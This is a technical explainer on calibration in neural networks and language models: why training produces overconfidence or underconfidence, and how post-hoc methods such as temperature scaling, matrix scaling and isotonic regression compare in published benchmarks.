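log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The slope of this curve is −(1 − p), which is negative for every m, so a larger lead always lowers the loss and no finite lead minimizes it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits increases every lead without changing its accuracy. Larger weights in the last layer are enough to scale up the logits.

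New data behave differently. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the predicted class always leads by m, and that the network is right on all its training examples but on only 90% of new ones. When it is wrong, the true class has a lead of −m, so the average loss on new data is

0.9 · log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.1 · log(1 + eᵐ)

| Lead m | Confidence | Accuracy on new data | Training loss | Loss on new data |
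|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The training loss falls with every row. The loss on new data is lowest at a lead of 2.2, where the confidence matches the accuracy. It then rises because each wrong prediction adds a loss roughly equal to its lead.

If the network also got 10% of its training examples wrong, the training loss would have the same form as the loss on new data, and the lead would stop growing at 2.2. Mistakes on the training data therefore limit the network's confidence, and a network large enough to fit every example has no such limit. In *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues give this as a prime reason for poor calibration in high-capacity networks, where the log loss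 overfits but the error rate does not.

The lead grows more slowly as it gets larger, because the slope of the loss falls from 0.018 at a lead of 4 to 0.0003 at a lead of 8. If each training step raises the lead in proportion to the slope, the lead grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, and each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. A real network therefore ends up with a finite lead, and its confidence depends partly on how long it trained.

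Guo and colleagues saw log loss and accuracy diverge while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. During the rest of training, the log loss rose again while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities but a test error two percentage points higher, so people who select networks by accuracy will tend to pick overconfident ones.

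### The 2017 study of causes

The same paper made overconfidence a standard topic in deep learning. It cited a 2005 study that had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, and described the poor calibration of newer networks as surprising. On CIFAR-100, LeNet had an ECE of 4.9 points and the 110-layer ResNet had 16.5. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where LeNet had 3.0 points and the ResNet 4.6.

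Part of the reason is that CIFAR-10 is easier. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the error rate was 2.0%, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.4 points. Comparing calibration errors across datasets can therefore mislead if the error rates are ignored.

To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied four things, one at a time:

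- **Depth.** With 64 filters per layer, the ECE of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 grew substantially as they added layers.
- **Width.** With 14 layers, it also grew substantially as they added filters per layer. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes training faster and more stable. Adding it to a six-layer network raised accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, whatever the learning rate.
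- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, less weight decay meant worse calibration, and calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the point of best accuracy.

The effects of depth and width fit the mechanism above, since a larger network can fit more of its training data. The effect of weight decay fits too, because it penalizes large logits. Suppose a model has a single weight equal to the lead m, and we add a penalty of 0.01m² to the log loss. The total is lowest at a lead of about 2.8, which gives a confidence of 94%. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the best lead is about 4.7 and the confidence is 99%. According to Guo and colleagues, the best ImageNet networks of 2015 all used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

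The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, and the paper gives no firm reason for it. It also states that it cannot claim causality for any of the four factors. Each experiment changes one setting in a particular small network, so the results are weaker evidence about networks that differ in many settings at once.

### Training choices that lower confidence

**Label smoothing** changes the target. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes away a small share α and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each of the others. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, write the resulting loss as a sum of two parts:

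(1 − α) · (−log p_true) + α · (average of −log pₖ over all classes)

The first part is the ordinary log loss, scaled down. The second is lowest when all classes have the same probability and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it penalizes extreme outputs. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The training loss is lowest at a confidence of 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9, and rises if the lead grows further. The loss is the same as if 5% of the training labels were wrong, so it again limits how far training raises the confidence.

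**Mixup** changes the inputs as well, blending two random training examples and their labels in the same proportion. An image made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the target 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and the log loss on it is lowest at exactly those outputs. Because most training targets are now mixed, the network can no longer reduce its loss by being nearly certain everywhere. Its outputs have to change gradually between training examples, which also tends to lower its confidence on unblended images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes the effect as encouraging confident predictions only where the training examples are well separated.

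**Focal loss** leaves the targets alone and changes the weight of each example. It multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the true class rises:

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

With the common choice of γ = 2, the push towards a larger lead is 60% as strong as under the log loss at p = 0.5, 3% as strong at p = 0.9, and about 0.03% as strong at p = 0.99. Examples that the network already classifies well therefore contribute very little, and their logits almost stop growing. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) explains that easy examples keep inflating the logits under the log loss, even at high confidence, and that the focal factor limits this.

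Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper scoring rule. With two classes, unlimited data and a true probability of 0.8 for one class, label smoothing with α = 0.1 has its lowest expected loss at an output of 0.77 for that class, and focal loss with γ = 2 at about 0.63. Both methods therefore train networks towards underconfident probabilities, which improves calibration only when it happens to offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

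Horowitz and Gal's own measurements suggest that whether the two offset each other depends on the data. They trained networks with each loss and measured the log loss on test data before and after temperature scaling, which corrects only the overall level of confidence. The table shows three of their eleven settings, and each cell gives the log loss before scaling, then after. Lower values are better.

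| Dataset | Trained with log loss | Trained with focal loss | Trained with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (wide ResNet) | 0.197 → 0.158 | 0.157 → 0.157 | 0.184 → 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100 (wide ResNet) | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.837 |
| Covertype (table of forest data) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.277 → 0.259 |

On the two image datasets, the correction helped the networks trained with log loss a lot but barely helped those trained with focal loss, so focal loss had already set the level of confidence about right. On Covertype, the network trained with log loss hardly needed correcting, and focal loss made the probabilities much worse, most likely by making them underconfident.

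The table also shows that much of the benefit comes only from changing the overall level of confidence. On CIFAR-10, focal loss had a large advantage before temperature scaling and almost none after it. Label smoothing was better calibrated than ordinary training on both image datasets before temperature scaling, but worse afterwards. Across the CIFAR settings, the spread in ECE between training methods fell from 2.2–6.3 points before temperature scaling to 0.5–1.1 points after it. Focal loss kept a real advantage on CIFAR-100, so the choice of loss can affect more than the level of confidence.

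### Image networks since 2017

Some measurements contradict the claim that "modern neural networks are overconfident", which became a standard opening sentence in papers on calibration and remains one in 2026. *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) notes in a footnote that the ImageNet networks it tested were often slightly underconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared recent image classifiers and found that the newest were among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions (the small sliding filters that ResNets consist of).

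*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer. The recent networks were pretrained on very large image collections and trained with heavier regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). All three were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images.

The newer networks were also worse calibrated than some of the older ones. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the Vision Transformer. As in 2017, the newer network was more accurate but worse calibrated, though this time it was underconfident instead of overconfident. Most of ConvNeXt's error again came from the overall level of its confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer.

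Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable, but this depends on how the probabilities are used. If a doctor reviews every image with a low probability, an underconfident network flags many images that don't need review. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, probabilities too close to 50% lead to needless treatment, because some patients with a true risk below 20% get a prediction above it.

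The study does not establish why the recent networks are underconfident. Such networks are often trained with both label smoothing and mixup, which could explain the underconfidence, but pretraining and architecture changed at the same time. The researchers say that separating these factors would take large-scale training experiments.

They found some evidence that architecture is not the whole explanation. They took pretrained versions of ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT and trained them further on four medical tasks: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The datasets ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the other two, whereas on ImageNet the more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Calibration on ImageNet may therefore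 be a poor basis for choosing a network for a hospital.

Measurements from 2026 also show no consistent direction of miscalibration. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained image classifiers with several losses designed for better calibration, and some of the final networks were overconfident while others were underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* examined five large pretrained models that forecast time series and found no systematic tendency either way. The 2017 result still describes networks trained the way Guo and colleagues trained theirs, from scratch on a small dataset with few safeguards against overfitting, but it is out of date as a statement about neural networks in general.

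### Language models on multiple-choice questions

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens (words and pieces of words), and at each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To test it on a multiple-choice question, researchers show it the question and the options, then read the probabilities it gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The most probable letter is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence.

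Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining minimises the log loss on a huge amount of text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct ones. Base models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is that pretraining goes through most of its text only once or a few times, so memorising the text can't lower the loss much.

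Post-training usually damages this calibration. OpenAI documented the effect early on in its GPT-4 technical report, but few developers have published such measurements since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Developers of open models release both the base and post-trained versions, so the two can be compared directly. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with plain text and once in the chat format, which marks the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The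 calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | Error, base | Error, post-trained (plain) | Error, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
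| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Average calibration error rose by 13.1 points from post-training itself and by another 2.7 points from the chat format. In both Gemma models, the final calibration error is almost equal to the error rate, as would happen if the models assigned nearly 100% probability to every answer they chose.

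These figures probably cover only the probability of the chosen option, although the paper describes its measure as covering all four options. A model with 58% accuracy that always gave one option a probability of 100% would have an error of 42 points on the chosen option but only 21 points across all four, and the value for Gemma 3 4B fits the first calculation. The comparison between base and post-trained versions holds either way.

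The chat format has a larger effect when researchers ask a model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the token "true". This probability averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own message than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

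### Why rewards produce overconfidence

A short calculation shows why post-training can have this effect. Suppose that answer A to some question is correct with probability 0.7, given everything the model has to go on, and answer B with probability 0.3. Under the log loss, the best probability for A is 0.7. Now suppose that the model instead picks an answer at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. If it picks A with probability p, its expected reward is

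0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1. Always choosing the most likely answer gives the highest average reward, and assigning that answer a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.99 does not increase it.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. A standard penalty, subtracted from the reward, is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The odds of A over B that maximize the penalized reward are the old odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is A's expected reward minus B's. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.4, the odds rise from 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes the probability of A from 70% to 99%. A stronger penalty would keep it closer to 70%.

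Experimental results are consistent with this account, although they mostly come from questions with open-ended answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example answers with the log loss, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, and its loss is not proper. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Unlike the MMLU comparison, this one separates the steps of post-training, and it suggests that the preference step caused most of the miscalibration in this model.

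Rewarding correct answers has the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers used such rewards to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so right and wrong answers ended up with nearly the same confidence. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

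Larger models tend to have smaller calibration errors after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale. In the MMLU table, the larger post-trained model in each family has the smaller calibration error, but it also gives fewer wrong answers. Relative to the rate of wrong answers, the large and small models in each family are about equally overconfident.

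### What decides the direction of the error

A network is overconfident if training pushes its confidence above its accuracy on new data, and underconfident if its confidence stays below that accuracy. The same training method can produce either result, depending on how hard the task is. For example, the training loss of the two-class network with label smoothing is lowest at a confidence of 95%. If its confidence on new data is also 95%, the network is underconfident by 4 percentage points on an easy task where it is right 99% of the time, and overconfident by 10 points on a hard task where it is right 85% of the time.

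Calibration also depends on the length of training. In the first table of this section, the network starts out underconfident, with 73% confidence and 90% accuracy, and ends up overconfident without any change in its predicted classes. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues saw calibration fluctuate from epoch to epoch, in ways that depended on the dataset and the architecture.

These patterns allow reasonable first guesses about a network's calibration. A network trained for a long time on a small dataset with ordinary labels is likely to be overconfident, as is a language model after training on preferences or rewards. Underconfidence is more likely in an image network trained with extensive pretraining, label smoothing and mixup, then applied to a task that is easy for it. The architecture alone is a much weaker guide, since further training on a new task can change the calibration of the same design.

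Subtracting accuracy from average confidence on held-out data shows whether a network is overconfident or underconfident overall. With 500 independent cases and an accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 5 points is unlikely to be chance. A gap near zero is less informative, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others, so a reliability diagram is worth checking too.

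## Correcting a single network's probabilities after training

Most recalibration methods leave the trained network unchanged and fit a small function that turns its probabilities into better ones. This takes little compute and works even for a network that one can run but not retrain. The main choice is how flexible to make the function. It must be flexible to correct more than simple errors, but a flexible function needs more data, and with too little it makes the probabilities worse.

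### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the most widely used method. It has four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of labelled cases that the network did not train on. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images.
2. Freeze the network and record its logits on these cases.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set when all logits are divided by T.
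4. Divide the logits of every new case by the same T before applying the softmax.

Dividing the logits (4, 1, 0) by a temperature of T = 2 gives (2, 0.5, 0), which changes the probabilities from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

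The earlier two-class network, whose predicted class always leads by 4, has a confidence of 98.2% but is right on only 90% of new cases. The log loss on new cases is lowest at a lead of 2.2, so the fitted temperature T is 4/2.2, or about 1.8, which lowers the confidence to 90%. Fitting T on the training data would instead raise the confidence to 100%, because the network is right on every training example and the log loss there keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero.

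Step 3 is an easy calculation. Write a for 1/T. The log loss of one case is then

log Σⱼ exp(a·zⱼ) − a·z_true

and its slope with respect to a is Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_true, where the pⱼ are the rescaled probabilities. The first term is the logit that the true class would have on average if the probabilities were right. If the true classes have lower logits than that, the network is overconfident and a should fall. The slope never decreases as a grows, so there is a single lowest point, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

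A faulty implementation can still make the probabilities worse. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested several implementations in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. Guo and colleagues' original 2017 code often failed to reach the minimum loss and raised the log loss by 0.028 on average, while a version that uses bisection lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed their code.

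Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error by adjusting a single number. In the 2017 study, it reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9 points.

### Errors that one number cannot repair

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs and always gives its prediction a probability of 90%. It is right 97% of the time when it predicts "cat" and 83% of the time when it predicts "dog", and the two predictions are equally common. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches the probability it gives, so the best temperature is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. The network remains underconfident by 7 percentage points when it predicts "cat" and overconfident by 7 points when it predicts "dog".

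A single temperature also fails when the error depends on the confidence. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, gives the example of a model that predicts 0.6 for an event that happens 50% of the time and 0.9 for an event that happens 99% of the time. Moving 0.6 to 0.5 would take an infinite temperature, while moving 0.9 to 0.99 takes a temperature of 0.48, so any single temperature leaves at least one of the predictions wrong.

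### Platt scaling for two classes

Platt scaling adds a second number. John Platt introduced it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with predicted probability p, let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log odds. The new probability is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The shift b moves all predictions towards one class, as the cat and dog network needs. If z is the log odds of "cat", then with a = 1.15 and b = 0.94, a 90% prediction of "cat" becomes 97%, and a 90% prediction of "dog" becomes 83%. The shift can also change the predicted class, for example from "dog" to "cat" when a photograph's probability of "cat" rises from 45% to 67%.

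A straight line in the log odds is exactly right if z is normally distributed in each class with the same variance. By Bayes' rule, the correct log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities, plus a constant. The logarithm of each density is quadratic in z, and when the variances are equal, the z² terms cancel and leave a straight line. If the variances differ, a z² term remains, which is the reason for quadratic scaling, a recent method with three parameters. Beta calibration also has three parameters, and gives log p and log(1 − p) separate weights.

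With two or three parameters, overfitting is rarely a problem unless the calibration set is tiny. The greater risk is that the curve has the wrong shape. For example, the popular library scikit-learn applies Platt's formula to p instead of z. No choice of a and b then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this version distorts even a perfectly calibrated classifier. In 13 experiments with two-class image classifiers, *CalArena* found that it lowered the Brier score by 0.011 on average, while the version that uses log odds lowered it by 0.034.

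### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

With K classes, there are more ways to adjust the logits before the softmax. The table shows each method's new logit for class k and the number of parameters to fit.

| Method | New logit of class k | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | aₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
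| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ Wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling gives each class its own scale and shift, so it can correct errors that differ by class (*probly*, 2026). Matrix scaling also lets one class's logit affect another's. If photographs with a high logit for "wolf" are huskies more often than the network predicts, a positive weight from "wolf" to "husky" can correct this. Both methods can change the predicted class, which can raise or lower accuracy.

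Under a standard approximation, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 5,000 cases, one temperature adds 0.0001 and a matrix for 10 classes adds about 0.01, both small compared with the typical gain. With 100 classes, the approximation no longer holds because the matrix has twice as many parameters as there are cases. The matrix can then classify nearly every calibration case correctly, so it becomes overconfident for the same reason a large network does. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 25.5 points, and Guo and colleagues could not get it to converge on ImageNet.

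Vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling in their experiments. The fitted scales were nearly the same for every class, so most of the networks' calibration error came from the overall level of confidence.

Vector scaling has a less obvious weakness when there are many classes. Adding the same constant to all logits does not change the softmax, but once each class has its own scale, the constant changes the probabilities. On ImageNet, *CalArena* found that vector scaling fitted to raw logits never improved on the original probabilities. Fitting it to the logarithms of the probabilities instead removes the constant, and this gave much better results.

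Dirichlet calibration applies the formula of matrix scaling to the logarithms of the probabilities. To limit overfitting, it penalizes large shifts and large weights between different classes. This helps, but often not enough. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss of the ResNet by 0.60, whereas Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.40 and plain matrix scaling raised it by 35. The paper that introduced Dirichlet calibration recommends choosing the strength of the penalty separately for each dataset, which might have given a better result.

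### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The methods so far assume a formula for the correction. Histogram binning does not. It sorts the calibration cases into bins by predicted probability and gives every new case in a bin the frequency observed there:

q = (events in the bin) / (cases in the bin)

Histogram binning groups predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of positive cases in its bin. If 48 of 60 cases with predictions near 0.9 turn out positive, a new prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The method has one parameter per bin, and usually 10 to 15 bins. It can follow any pattern of errors, but a bin with few cases gives an unreliable frequency. It also discards information, since predictions of 0.81 and 0.89 may get the same value.

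Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It looks for the step function that never decreases as the predicted probability rises and that has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The algorithm sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each outcome as its own step. Whenever a step is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and takes their average. Take five cases:

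| Predicted probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third cases are in the wrong order, so they share the value 0.5. The method has one parameter per step, and the data determine the number of steps. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, a 2026 paper, describes the method as more flexible than temperature scaling but more variable when the calibration set is small.

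The example also shows that the case with the lowest prediction gets a fitted value of exactly 0 whenever it is negative, and the case with the highest prediction gets exactly 1 whenever it is positive. Both are likely with a good classifier. A single new positive case assigned 0, or negative case assigned 1, then has an infinite log loss unless the software limits how extreme the probabilities can get. The effect on the Brier score is much smaller.

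Both methods are designed for yes-or-no events. To use them with K classes, people usually fit a separate function for each class against all the others, then divide the results by their sum. Even if each function is correct, the division can make the probabilities wrong. For example, it turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

### Structured matrix scaling

Structured matrix scaling keeps all K(K + 1) parameters of matrix scaling but uses them only as far as the data justify it. It first applies temperature scaling, so that the logits of all networks have a similar scale. Then it fits a matrix that starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and penalises departures from it. There are three groups of parameters: the K scales on the diagonal, the K(K − 1) weights between different classes, and the K shifts. The penalty on each group is

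λ · (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ · (size of the parameters)

where n is again the number of calibration cases, and λ, ρ and τ are constants chosen in advance.

Suppose all three constants are 1 and there are 5,000 calibration cases. With 10 classes, the size is multiplied by 0.002 for the scales and by 0.018 for the weights between classes. With 100 classes, the factors are 0.02 and 1.98. The penalty therefore restricts the weights between classes most when there are many of them. The result stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data, but can move towards vector scaling and then full matrix scaling as the data increases.

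In the 1,365 tabular experiments, which covered seven types of model on 65 datasets, Berta and colleagues measured the average change in log loss on test data:

| Method | Change in log loss |
|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 |
| Temperature scaling (best version) | −0.0148 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 |

Structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat every other by a statistically significant margin. Its advantage on images depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the log loss of the small LeNet by 0.273, about twice as much as temperature scaling did (0.134). For the 110-layer ResNet, it lowered the loss by 0.608 and temperature scaling by 0.602. Almost all of the ResNet's correctable error was in its overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling adjusts with a single number.

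### Temperatures that vary between inputs

Another way to extend temperature scaling is to give different inputs different temperatures. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, do this with two parameters. For each new case, they compute the share q of calibration cases with the same or a lower confidence, and set

T = a · (1 − q) + b

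The values of a and b are positive and chosen to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. If both are 1, the most confident predictions get a temperature of 1, those in the middle 1.5, and the least confident 2. The predicted class still cannot change, because each case's logits are all divided by the same number.

The method had the lowest ECE in 14 of 15 pairings of a network with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 8.6 points without correction, 5.3 with temperature scaling, 3.1 with isotonic regression and 2.6 with the new method. The researchers also tried more flexible curves for T, made of up to ten straight pieces. On ordinary CIFAR-100, these lowered the ECE by no more than 0.02 points. On a version with very unequal class sizes, ten pieces raised it from 8.4 to 8.8 points, so even 11 parameters were enough to cause overfitting.

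These results use 15-bin ECE, which can rank methods differently from a proper scoring rule. The formula gives less confident predictions a higher temperature, so it cannot correct a network that needs the opposite.

*Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) describes a much more flexible method. A small extra network reshapes the logits of each input, and can widen the gaps between the leading classes while narrowing those between the others. It never changes the order of the logits, so accuracy stays the same. To save computation, it reshapes only the largest logits, such as the top 100 on ImageNet, and shifts the rest as a group.

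### CalArena: a comparison of methods

Most papers on recalibration test a new method on a handful of networks, often using the ECE. CalArena compares dozens of methods in 1,791 experiments, by the counts in its summary table. Each experiment fits a method to one model's predictions on a calibration set, then uses it to correct that model's predictions on a test set. Only 41 experiments use images, and the rest use tabular data.

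Berta and colleagues rank the methods by how much they lower the Brier score on the test set. Any improvement must come from lower calibration error, since that is the only part of the score recalibration can reduce. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also reflects any loss of information caused by a method.

The table shows the average reduction in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, for experiments with more than two classes. Negative values mean the method made the predictions worse. CalArena has no ImageNet results for matrix methods because fitting a million parameters was too slow.

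| Method | Classical tabular models (520 experiments) | Image classifiers (20) | ImageNet classifiers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 5.17 | not run |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Platt scaling, class by class | 0.50 | 4.52 | 0.11 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | 0.06 | not run |
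| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −10.12 | not run |
| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | −0.13 | 0.29 | −11.04 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −4.39 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

Methods that apply a smooth formula to the logits did best overall. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate, which is the share of other methods it beat, averaged over experiments. On the 20 image experiments, its win rate was close to 95%. With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log odds and beta calibration ranked highest. Splines, which are smooth curves without a fixed formula, ranked fourth in both settings.

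The benefit of recalibration depended on the model. Image classifiers improved a lot with almost any sensible method. In 84 experiments with recent tabular models and more than two classes, the best method reduced the Brier score by only 0.0003 on average, so those models hardly needed recalibration.

Ensemble temperature scaling uses fitted weights to mix the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. On ImageNet, it reduced the Brier score the most, by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for plain temperature scaling. Plain temperature scaling reduced log loss more, by 0.040 compared with 0.026.

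Histogram binning with equal-mass bins did the most harm. With 25,000 calibration images in 1,000 classes, there are about 25 images of goldfish. The top one of ten bins for "goldfish" holds 2,500 images, so at most 1% of them can show a goldfish. A photograph to which the network gave a 99% probability of "goldfish" therefore gets 1% or less, as do many other photographs. Each photograph is also in the top bin for about 100 classes on average, and those classes get similar probabilities. As a result, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points, although the ECE improved by 2.8 points, almost as much as with temperature scaling.

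The ranking of histogram binning and isotonic regression also depends on the measure. Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning usually had a lower ECE, but isotonic regression had a lower Brier score than both kinds of histogram binning in all seven parts of CalArena. Isotonic regression often did badly on log loss, as expected of a method that can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. On the 20 image experiments, it lowered the Brier score by 0.042 but raised the log loss by 0.12. On ImageNet, it raised the log loss by 4.6.

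The same four researchers developed structured matrix scaling, quadratic scaling and CalArena, so independent tests would be valuable. The published data and code make such tests easy to run. All methods used fixed settings, which may have disadvantaged Dirichlet calibration. The comparison also leaves out language models.

### Unlimited data and small calibration sets

With unlimited data, recalibration can't make a proper loss worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, for any proper loss, the best way to transform a score is to replace it with the true frequency of the event among the cases given that score. This is at least as good as leaving the scores unchanged, which is one of the possible transformations.

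Even the best recalibration function cannot remove the grouping loss. In a simulation with known true probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration brought the calibration error close to zero but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Training the model on a second feature reduced the grouping loss substantially. For a yes-or-no event, a function that never decreases also cannot improve the ranking of the cases, and the AUC stays the same apart from ties.

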